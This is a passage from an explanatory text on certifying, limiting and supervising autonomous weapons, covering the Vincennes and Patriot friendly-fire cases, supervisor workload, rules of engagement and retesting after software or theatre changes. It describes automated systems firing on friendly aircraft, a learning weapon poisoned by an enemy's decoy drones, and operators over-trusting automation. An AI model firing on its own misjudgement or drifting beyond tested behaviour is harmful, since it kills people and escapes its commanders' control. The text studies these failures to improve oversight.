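A simple rule would help more than further tests of the classifier. The approving officials could require controllers to hold every aircraft outside the zone until the crew confirms by radio that the system is off. If a radio failed, a helicopter would then stay outside instead of flying into an armed zone. The rule would not cover pilots who never contact the controllers, so the case would still need the evidence about the software. It would also need a separate claim about how well the system stops drones, because a system that never fires would satisfy the claim about helicopters without stopping any drones.

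Assurance cases can fail badly if people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An independent team assigned to find the weakest parts of the case would be a useful precaution. For an autonomous weapon, that team would need access to the raw test data as well as the developer's summary.

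### Earning permission task by task

The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems describes task-based certification, in which a weapon can be approved for one task at a time. A new officer on a ship qualifies in much the same way, standing watch under supervision before standing it alone.

The evaluators might first let the base-defence system only track objects and warn the crew. Next it could recommend shots, with a person approving each one. It might then fire by itself at single drones in clear weather, and only much later at eight drones or in fog. At each stage the system can log what it would have done with more permission, as in the procedure Porter and colleagues modelled on the training of doctors.

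Collecting this evidence takes time when the events are rare. If two friendly aircraft pass near the base each day, logging 299 encounters takes about five months. The crew's decisions are also an imperfect standard. A tired crew may approve whatever the system recommends, and the log will then show close agreement even when both are wrong. Evaluators should check a sample of the decisions against flight records.

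Certifying each task separately doesn't guarantee that the system can perform them together. A system might track eight drones reliably and fire at one reliably, but assign two missiles to the same drone when it does both at once. Evaluators therefore need to test combinations of tasks and switches between modes. They also need a rule for withdrawing permission. For example, two wrong recommendations in a month could send the system back to the previous stage until engineers find the cause.

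The philosopher Jovana Davidovic and the law professor Mitt Regan support gradual fielding. In *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2023), they argue that before any war begins, a state has a moral duty to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously and review their legality before deploying them. They say it must also avoid developing them in a way that frightens rivals into deploying poorly tested weapons of their own.

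Gradual fielding fits these duties well. Closed test ranges cannot reproduce war, so some of the evidence has to come from use, and starting with narrow, supervised tasks exposes fewer people to undiscovered faults. Gradual fielding may also look less threatening to a rival than a sudden deployment of thousands of autonomous weapons, although the rival could just as easily see the early stages as a sign that a larger deployment will follow.

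The strongest reason for going faster is that people also die during delays. If drones hit a base every night, five months of supervised operation could lead to more deaths than the faults it would reveal. Officials could then reasonably skip a stage if they limit the area or the number of missiles. Civilians near the base also deserve consideration, because they bear part of the risk of what is in effect a test, and nobody has asked for their consent.

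Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's newest programme for autonomous weapons, is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and relies heavily on evidence from use. In an October 2026 letter about the project, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military expands and which it cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* also quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

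Judging weapons by results in the field is sensible, and a paper approval can be worthless, but combat performance usually means targets destroyed. A drone can do well on that measure while also hitting things it should have left alone. Task-based certification would also count those errors and near misses, and would keep the drone to a narrow task until there was enough evidence about both its successes and its errors. The letter, as MeriTalk describes it, sets no such condition for expanding a system.

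## Setting limits and supervision for an operation

An approved operating envelope covers every place and season in which a military might use a weapon, so it is usually far too wide for one night at one base. Commanders narrow it for each operation by choosing where the weapon may fire, at what, for how long and on whose authority. They also decide who will watch it.

### Zones, corridors and armed periods

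The invented base-defence system may attack small drones within 5 km, in armed periods of 30 minutes. Suppose a field hospital opens to the east of the base and drones usually attack between one and three in the morning. The commander could forbid firing in a 60-degree sector over the hospital, which reduces the area from 79 to 65 square kilometres, and arm the system only during those two hours, which reduces the number of armed periods from 48 to four a day. In the system's assurance case, the risk of firing at a crewed aircraft was at most about 9 per cent a year if failures were independent. The new limits reduce that upper bound to about 0.7 per cent, but the system could not fire at drones that attack outside those hours or while they are in the eastern sector.

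The commander should also ask how many of the trials took place at night. Limiting a weapon to a narrower set of conditions makes it safer only if testers tried it reasonably often in those conditions.

When several kinds of weapon operate in the same airspace, planners divide it into weapon engagement zones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual of US air-defence doctrine, defines these as blocks of airspace in which one kind of weapon is normally assigned to engage threats. Fighter aircraft have separate zones from missiles launched from the ground or from ships, which protects friendly fighters from friendly missiles even if nobody has identified each aircraft. At sea, the missile zone moves with the aircraft carrier.

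Missiles and fighters can also work in a joint zone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this appropriate only if commanders are highly confident in their picture of the air and can keep their fighters out of the missiles' way. A ship with failing identification equipment, like the Gettysburg in 2024, could not meet that condition. But their manual also gives low-flying cruise missiles as a reason to use a joint zone and accept more risk to friendly aircraft.

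Corridors protect aircraft that have to cross a zone. Planners publish them in airspace control orders, which apply for a set period and also list restricted and no-fire areas. An aircraft that flies the right route at the right height and time looks friendly even if its transponder has failed, but so does an enemy drone on the same route. If a protected corridor leads all the way to the invented base, a drone at 60 metres a second can fly down it for 83 seconds without drawing fire. The commander could open the corridor only for scheduled flights, or let the system fire into it only with a person's approval.

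### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders also set how sure a crew must be before it fires. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only if attacked or formally ordered to, according to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*.

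The orders differ mainly in how they treat unknown aircraft. Suppose a radar shows ten aircraft, and the crew has confirmed four as hostile and three as friendly. The three still unknown to the crew are an enemy drone, a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder and a civilian light aircraft.

| Order | Enemy aircraft the crew may attack | Friendly or civilian aircraft it may attack |
|---|---|---|
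| Free | 5 | 2 |
| Tight | 4 | 0 |
| Hold | Only those that attack, unless an order comes | 0 |

The table assumes that "confirmed" means correct. On that assumption, "tight" looks like an excellent choice, since it spares two innocent aircraft and lets one drone through. But in 2003 a computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, so the aircraft counted as a hostile target under the computer's criteria. With an autonomous weapon, someone must also translate the order into software, for example by defining "confirmed hostile" as a classifier score above 0.99 and a matching radar track. A commander who orders "tight" without knowing that definition has only a vague idea of what the weapon will do.

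Under US Air Force doctrine, air-defence commanders may delegate these orders and two other tools to lower levels. The other two are warning conditions, which describe how likely an attack is, and fire control orders, such as "cease fire", which govern particular engagements.

Permission to engage can also depend on the type of target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a force in which the smallest short-range units may decide to fire at drones and cruise missiles, while decisions about enemy aircraft normally stay with a sector commander or higher. The stricter rule for aircraft makes sense because a mistake is more likely to kill a friendly or civilian crew, and there is usually more time to ask.

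Headquarters can supervise its missile units in two main ways. Under centralised control, a unit must ask permission to fire at every target. Under decentralised control, it fires on its own authority while headquarters watches and steps in when necessary, for example to save a friendly aircraft. A unit that loses all communications switches to "autonomous operations" and follows the orders it already has. "Autonomous" here describes the people in the unit, whose weapon may be fully manual.

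### Firing rules on Aegis ships

Crews of US warships with the Aegis combat system enter many of these choices into the computer beforehand as rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement sets how the computer handles a track that meets certain conditions, such as speed, height, range, bearing and reply to an identification signal.

Paul Scharre describes how crews use such rules in his book *Army of None* (2018), for which he visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. Aegis has four modes. Manual mode leaves the most to the crew. Semi-automatic mode automates part of the work, but a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps but still needs a person to act before a missile launches. Auto-Special is the only mode in which the ship fires by itself at whatever fits an active rule, while the crew watches and can stop it. The crew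 can also block all firing with a switch.

A captain can prepare different rules for different threats, test them in simulation and switch on only those that suit the current situation. This allows the captain to think carefully beforehand about decisions that might later have to be made in seconds. For example, a ship might fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles while people still decide whether to fire at anything that flies higher.

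Prepared rules are limited to what the ship measures, so a rule about airliners has to be written in terms of height, speed, route and transponder codes. Rules can also combine to produce an order that perhaps nobody intended. If one rule labels unidentified objects on a certain bearing as hostile and another orders the ship to fire at hostile objects within 20 km, the two rules combined order it to fire at unidentified objects on that bearing within that range. Crews therefore need to test all the active rules together.

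*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Aegis with the Army's Patriot to show how organisations can use the same technologies in very different ways. Reviewing the machine alone would miss this difference, because training and habit determine how readily a crew turns the automatic mode on.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, authorised the shot, believing the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack.

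The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by military and civilian aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member reported a military identification code associated with F-14s, but the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigators thought the ship's equipment had probably picked up a different aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left it pointed at the airport. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

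Crew members then told the captain, Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat.

The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis system had worked as designed. They thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in its computer. They blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", their term for how the crew fitted new information to its expectation of an attack. Intelligence had warned of trouble around the Independence Day holiday, and the crew remembered the attack on the USS Stark a year earlier.

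The system had design flaws, even if it worked as designed. The ship's large screens did not show an aircraft's height, so crew members had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers in their heads during a gun battle. Some later analysts also suspect a mix-up of track numbers. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers, and the system kept one and then reused the other for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen the wrong height.

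A narrow automatic rule for sea-skimming missiles would not have matched an airliner at 12,000 feet, so in this case it would have done better than the people did, but the Patriot's broad rules in 2003 did worse than an attentive person might have. Requiring a human decision adds protection only if the person has correct information from outside the chain of reports that produced the error, and enough time to use it.

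### How many weapons one person can supervise

Researchers on robots use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out its main ideas in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Interaction time is how long the person needs to attend to one machine. Neglect time is how long the machine then works acceptably on its own. The usual version is

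fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 110 seconds, one person can attend to 11 others in the meantime. Fan-out, the number of drones one person can handle, is therefore 110/10 + 1, or 12.

At that number the supervisor is busy every second and never loses track of what is happening. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied the delays that the formula leaves out. A vehicle waits while the supervisor finishes with another one, and it waits even longer if the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 per cent, a cut that would turn 12 vehicles into 4. Even when the vehicles carried on by themselves unless the supervisor objected, the prediction fell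 by 36 per cent.

Averages are especially misleading for weapons, because targets tend to arrive together. Suppose eight appear at once, the weapon must fire within 20 seconds, and a person needs 10 seconds to check each target. One person can check only two in that time, so the weapon must either fire at the other six unchecked or let them get away. Checking all eight would take four people working without interfering with each other, or one person with 80 seconds. If the targets are drones approaching at 60 metres a second, gaining the extra minute requires detecting them 3.6 km farther away.

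An enemy will deliberately send targets in groups, but even random arrivals bunch up. If alerts average eight every two minutes and each takes 10 seconds to check, the supervisor is busy only two-thirds of the time. But under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random arrivals, three or more alerts fall in the same 10-second stretch about 3 per cent of the time, or about 11 times an hour. Three checks take 30 seconds. If each target must be checked within 20 seconds of its alert, the last deadline passes before the supervisor can finish, so at least one target goes unchecked.

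Treating a group as one target can save time. A supervisor may reasonably approve one attack on eight drones in close formation. But if the drones are friendly, that one mistake destroys all eight.

### Experiments with supervisors

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets, alongside other duties. Each participant handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and both performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16. Performance tended to drop once people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the fan-out example, applying that threshold reduces the limit from 12 drones to eight. However, the threshold is for overall performance, and the supervisor with random alerts was just below it but still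 missed targets several times an hour.

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) compared three ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. They asked 12 people to find targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved what the computer proposed, or let it proceed unless they objected. For half of them, the computer's advice was wrong 5 per cent of the time, and nobody had told them how reliable it was. Approving each proposal had clear advantages over both manual control and the veto. With only 12 participants and at most four drones, the study cannot show whether approval would keep its advantages with 40 drones.

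One person can supervise much larger groups by assigning tasks instead of controlling individual vehicles. In DARPA's OFFSET programme, a human "swarm commander" sent small air and ground robots on missions at a mock town used for military training. Julie Adams and colleagues measured workload during the last field exercise, in 2021, and concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that a single human can. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often exceeded the level that the researchers counted as overload.

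That result is impressive and came from real robots outdoors, but the robots carried no live weapons. The commander gave orders such as surrounding a building, and nobody had to judge 100 targets one by one. The result is much better evidence for using large swarms to scout than for having one person approve a swarm's attacks.

Even with a single target, people may defer to the machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which one a given picture had been and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. The robot's disagreements were random, yet people reversed their decision in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The pictures were hard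 to remember and the participants had no military training, so soldiers might resist better, but they would also be more tired and under more pressure, which could make them defer more.

### Hawley's research on Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for over 35 years. CNAS published his account of that work in *Patriot Wars*. In his view, the Army treated supervision as an easy job left over once the machine did the rest.

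Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the system cannot fire unless an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower down, among many kinds of aircraft, where the same logic could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. The Army's early instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. The mode became attractive in 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else.

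After the 1991 war, the Army trusted the automatic mode more while cutting crews' training and experience. Hawley warned about this in a paper he drafted in 1992. The Army returned to him after two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, the head of its air-defence branch, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The laboratory's team spent much of 2004 reading reports on the shootdowns, interviewing people and watching crews train.

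The first of three problems Hawley identifies is vigilance. People cannot watch closely for hours while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they must work out what is going on before they can intervene. Norman Mackworth found a similar limit in the 1940s, when volunteers watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of them after half an hour. Shorter shifts can help, but discipline cannot keep people attentive all day.

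Crews also trusted the system too much because it was usually right, they had been trained to rely on it, and checking seemed pointless. Finally, the training was too short and consisted largely of set drills, so crews learned to carry out a procedure without learning when the system was likely to be wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

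Hawley's account also explains part of the second shootdown that the official summary leaves out. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, the system falsely reported a ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker then found the F/A-18.

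The commanders had tried to make the system fire only with approval, rather than fire unless vetoed, but they used a switch meant for something else, and the officer either did not know or forgot what it would do. A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks that was unfair, and he has a point. The US directive, as reproduced in CNAS (2023), requires interfaces to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. A plain warning that "ready" would cause the system to fire might have been enough.

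The Army ignored Hawley's advice, so his account may reflect some hindsight. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board found similar problems with training and trust. Hawley also admits that researchers like him can predict what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many.

The Army added checks to the chain of command, and instructors now teach crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley still considered the training too short in 2017, and crews in operational tests continued to make similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a crew that insists on checking everything during a mass ballistic missile attack may let some missiles through.

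### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

People can influence an attack by approving each shot, by watching with a veto, or by setting limits before the weapon is armed. The most important difference is what happens when they do nothing:

| Form of involvement | If the person does nothing | The person has real influence if |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | The weapon holds fire | There is time to check the target, with information that does not all come from the weapon |
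| Supervising with a veto | The weapon fires | The person notices the problem early enough and the stop control works at once |
| Setting limits beforehand | The weapon acts within the limits | The surroundings stay as the person assumed until the limits expire |

In the example with eight targets and time to check two, requiring a person to approve each shot leaves six targets alone, while giving that person a veto lets six attacks go ahead unchecked. As with a weapon's backup behaviour, the choice should depend on which error is worse, and a commander may need to choose differently for two kinds of target in the same operation.

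Human approval is most effective for fixed targets that people can study for hours. It becomes a formality when a person approves the machine's recommendations every few seconds. Commanders can check for this by occasionally inserting false targets in exercises and counting how many the crew rejects. If a crew approves 98 of 100 known false targets, its approval does very little to prevent mistaken attacks.

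A veto works only if the system raises an alert and someone sees it, understands it, decides and acts within the time available. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that the means of intervention must work immediately, and that warnings should be noticeable and come early enough for a response. Designers can sometimes give operators more time by letting them abort an attack after launch. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second takes 20 seconds to reach a target 20 km away, so an operator who can abort it in flight has those 20 extra seconds to intervene.

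Limits set before an operation do not require anyone to react quickly, and run-time monitors can enforce some of them, such as limits on area and time. However, these limits go out of date. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that someone has entered since the commander last checked is about 5 per cent after half an hour and 45 per cent after six hours. A short armed period therefore helps preserve the commander's influence, and a loitering munition that searches for six hours needs either a much emptier area or another check during the search.

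In a monograph for the US Army War College Press, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what operators can do after they activate a lethal autonomous weapon, and to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process. This is the right approach for a close-in gun, where nearly all the useful decisions come before the attack. It would be a poor reason to deny operators a veto over a slow munition when they could easily have one. The people making earlier decisions also may not know what the weapon will encounter. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes this point about Patriot in 2003, when operators were in no position to question the sensor data once the assumptions behind automatic operation no longer held.

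Official wording leaves all three forms open. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO appropriate levels of judgement and care, according to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. None of these phrases specifies how many targets one person may supervise or how long a review must last. A commander could add such numbers to the orders for an operation, for example by limiting a munition to the number of simultaneous targets its supervisor has handled successfully in drills.

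### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified document and described it in the June report that NDTV carried. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

The revised doctrine foresees a shift to AI starting actions under human monitoring, in which people could veto an action but would no longer have to approve it first. One passage in the doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting goes further, stating that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It does not authorise any particular weapon, and directive 3000.09 still applies to the weapons that the military builds.

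The same publication warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. Hawley would presumably agree, though he would want to know how much training the monitors will get.

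A Pentagon official asked about the revision told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing present practice and the new chapter is about the future, so the two do not conflict. "In the loop" normally means that nothing happens until a person acts, but the official did not define "critical operational decisions". If the critical decision is a commander's choice of area and target type, the statement would be true even if a weapon picked every individual target by itself.

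The individual services are already adopting the revision, or soon will. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) for May to July notes that the US Air Force's targeting doctrine incorporates updates from the joint publication. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI might produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The example of eight targets and 20 seconds suggests that they are right to worry, at least if the number of reviewers stays the same.

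AI could also make the reviewers' work easier. The new doctrine describes software that would compare data on a target from several sources. Weeks before the doctrine was approved, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such anomalies for a person to review. That would be a good use of the technology, because people usually have time to check a flag before a planned strike on a building. It would help much less with a target that appears 20 seconds before the weapon has to fire.

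## Testing again after a change

The limits a commander sets for one night are based on tests run months or years earlier. Since then, engineers may have updated the software, the army may have moved the weapon to another country, or the enemy may have bought different drones. The old results still hold for the weapon and conditions tested, but they may not apply to the present ones.

After a change, testers have to decide which results it could have affected. For the invented base-defence system, a first guess might look like this:

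| Change | Earlier results that usually still hold | Results to obtain again |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written software | Hardware tests, and tests of programs that exchange no data with the changed one | The changed program, everything that uses its output, timing and the disarm switch |
| Retrained model | Radar, launcher, and separate limits on time and area | All classification, and any detector that uses the model's features |
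| New sensor | Interceptor flight, time-outs and most crew drills | Detection range, tracking and classification |
| New munition | Detection and classification | Flight, hit rate, falling debris and safe handling |
| New theatre | Clocks, switches, and behaviour in conditions that both places share | Radar performance, weather, background objects, air traffic and no-fire sectors |
| Adapted enemy | How the system treats friendly and civilian aircraft | How well it finds and stops the new threat |

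A change to one part can also alter a limit that seems unrelated. If a new interceptor takes 15 seconds per engagement instead of 10, the system can stop only five drones flying at top speed instead of eight, even though its radar and classifier haven't changed.

An enemy's adaptation is probably the easiest change to miss, because the defending side has changed nothing itself and so nobody requests new tests.

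Users also give existing weapons new tasks. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon has no crew to invent such a technique, so testers would have to show that the weapon can do the new task. The department also warns of the opposite error, in which commanders don't use a weapon in a new situation it could handle, or slow and outdated tests delay a change that soldiers need.

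### Why a small fix can have distant effects

Even in hand-written software, a partial correction can make things worse. The mathematician Robert Skeel argued in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that this contributed to the Patriot failure at Dhahran. Programmers had written a more accurate way to convert the clock's time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a slightly inaccurate time from an accurate one. If both times had contained the same kind of error, most of it would have cancelled out.

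A programmer can find the missing places by searching the code. With a learned model there is nothing comparable to search. Take the simple classifier from earlier, which separates drones from birds by speed alone, and suppose the weapon fires at scores above 0.7. It misses a slow drone, so the engineers add recordings of slow drones, which are wider than birds, and retrain the model with width as a second measurement:

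old: z = (v − 20) / 5

new: z = (v − 20) / 5 + 2 × (w − 0.5)

Here v is the speed in metres per second and w the width in metres. The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), as before.

| Object | Speed | Width | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 10 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Slow drone | 15 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Fast drone | 30 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Paraglider | 10 m/s | 10 m | 0.12 | Over 0.99 |

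The fix works on the slow drone and doesn't change how the weapon treats the bird or the fast drone. But the weapon will now shoot at paragliders, which it used to ignore. The training data contained nothing ten metres wide, so training did nothing to keep a paraglider's score low. A test on only birds and drones would not reveal the problem.

A neural network has the same weakness on a much larger scale, because it uses the same internal numbers to process every image. Training it on one new drone shifts many of those numbers slightly, which may push an unrelated image from just below the threshold to above it. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Sijie Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Such flips occur even when the new model is more accurate overall.

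Good scores on familiar data don't rule out a large change on other data. Four of the radar-image networks that Rainey and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate on familiar images but differed widely on images from a steeper angle.

### Updating the base-defence model

Suppose the enemy starts using a new fixed-wing drone, and the base-defence system often labels it a bird. Engineers retrain the classifier with pictures of the drone. To judge the update, testers need a record of what officials approved: the version of each program, a digital fingerprint of the model file, the radar settings, the type of interceptor and the trial conditions. Without this record, a team may carefully test the new model but overlook a radar setting that somebody changed the month before.

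The engineers then classify the change by what it could affect, since the number of altered lines or files is a poor guide. A new colour for a map symbol might need only a quick check with the crew. A retrained classifier needs a full set of classification tests, even if the developers added only 200 pictures. The old test results for the time-out and the area limit can still be used if both run in separate programs that the update doesn't touch. A detector for unusual data needs retesting if it uses the classifier's features, because its threshold may no longer suit the new model.

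Regression tests come next. Suppose testers keep 10,000 recordings of drones, birds and aircraft, and run both models on all of them. The old model gets 300 wrong and the new one gets 200 wrong. The new model may have corrected 220 old mistakes and made 120 new ones. If 15 of the new mistakes are helicopters labelled as drones, the update should not go ahead, even though the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. Testers therefore need to compare the models case by case and decide beforehand which new mistakes they will not accept.

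A fixed set of recordings gradually loses its value as a test. Developers see which recordings their model failed and train the next version to pass them, so test scores improve faster than performance in actual use. Testers can slow this down by keeping some recordings secret and regularly adding new ones.

Old recordings also contain few examples of the new drone, so the testers have to collect new data on it and on anything that looks like it, such as gliders and large gulls. They should do this in clear air, in fog and under jamming, with enough trials in each condition.

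The last step is to release the new model in stages. It could first run silently at five bases while the old model still controls the launcher. If two friendly aircraft pass each base every day, the testers will have 300 encounters after 30 days. One base might then use the new model with a person approving each shot, and other bases could follow if no errors appear in the logs. The team should write down in advance what will stop the release, such as a single decision to fire at a crewed aircraft.

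Each launcher also needs a way to return to the previous version. Crews should practise the switch, and testers should try it with the current radar software, because the old model may need data in a format that the radar no longer provides. Switching back also restores the old model's weakness against the new drone. If drones are killing people every night, commanders could reasonably release the update early, let the launcher fire by itself only at older types of drone, and have a person approve each shot at the new type.

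### From desert to coast

Moving a system can make more test evidence obsolete than updating it does. Suppose the army ships an unaltered system from a desert base to a coastal one. The written envelope allows the system only at the surveyed site, so officials have to approve a new envelope.

Some results carry over, because the time-out, the disarm switch and the missile count should work the same in both places, at least until salt corrodes a part. The radar tests are less useful, because sea waves return echoes that can hide low drones, and layers of humid air can bend the beam so that distant ships appear on the screen. Fog is likely to be more common, and helicopters may fly out to ships without contacting the base. A map of villages can't be used to keep falling debris away from fishing crews, because their boats move.

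The average failure rate from the desert does not carry over even if the system behaves identically in each condition. Suppose it wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of ordinary objects and 5 per cent of bird flocks as drones. In the desert, flocks make up 1 per cent of the objects it tracks, and the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0015

or about 0.15 per cent. On the coast, flocks make up 40 per cent:

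0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206

The rate is now about 2.1 per cent, 14 times as high as before. Testers can calculate this before the ship sails only if they recorded results separately for each condition, rather than just the average.

The sum also depends heavily on the figure for flocks, which the desert trials are unlikely to have measured well. Among 1,000 objects in the desert, the testers would have encountered about ten flocks. Even if the system had made no mistakes with them, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. It would be sensible to run the system on the coast for a few weeks with the launcher disarmed, count what it encounters, and spend most of the live trials on flocks, low drones over water and helicopters.

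### Weapons that learn during use

Some learning systems can keep changing their parameters after delivery. The Department of Defense notes that this is not yet widespread and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Someone watching the vehicle may barely notice the change until a mission requires it to cross brown ground.

Test results for such a system are only a snapshot, in the department's words. Its behaviour can drift gradually, or it can lose nearly all its original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. It is especially likely to forget how to handle rare situations because it gets no practice in them. For example, suppose the base-defence system retrains itself every night and gives that day's data a weight of 2 per cent. After 100 nights, the original training has a weight of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13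 per cent. If no helicopter came near the base in that time, the model may have lost most of what it learned about helicopters.

An enemy can also influence what the system learns. It could fly harmless drones past the base every evening until the system learned to ignore them, then put explosives on one. And if 100 bases each have a system that learns separately, the systems will soon differ, so a trial at one base is weak evidence about the others. The advantage is that the systems are less likely to share a fault.

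The argument for allowing such learning is that an enemy adapts quickly and a fixed model behaves predictably. The department thinks a trustworthy system of this kind could have a considerable advantage. But most of that advantage is available without letting each weapon change itself. The weapons can record data, engineers can retrain the model centrally, and the new version can go through the same tests as any other update. This is slower, but it could take days rather than months if the tests are mostly automatic.

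If commanders need a system to learn in the field, engineers can let it adjust only a few settings within fixed bounds, such as the radar's estimate of background noise. They can also rerun the fixed recordings after each adaptation and restore the previous version if the system fails. This check will catch a system that can no longer recognize the helicopters in the recordings, but not one that has learned something harmful about a situation nobody recorded.

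### Fast updates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly test results can become outdated. When the British government announced an agreement to share battlefield technology with Ukraine in June 2025, it said that drone technology there was evolving every six weeks on average. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that a new weapon in Ukraine was at its most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. He gave the example of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell whose success rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent within six weeks as the Russians adapted their jamming.

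Updates can also bring large gains. In the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. By comparison, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

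When the enemy adapts quickly, slow testing can leave a drone ineffective for much of the time. Suppose the enemy needs six weeks to counter each version of a drone, and the developers then need two weeks to write an update and four to test it. The drone is effective for six weeks out of every twelve, or 50 per cent of the time. Cutting testing to one week would raise that to six weeks out of nine, or 67 per cent.

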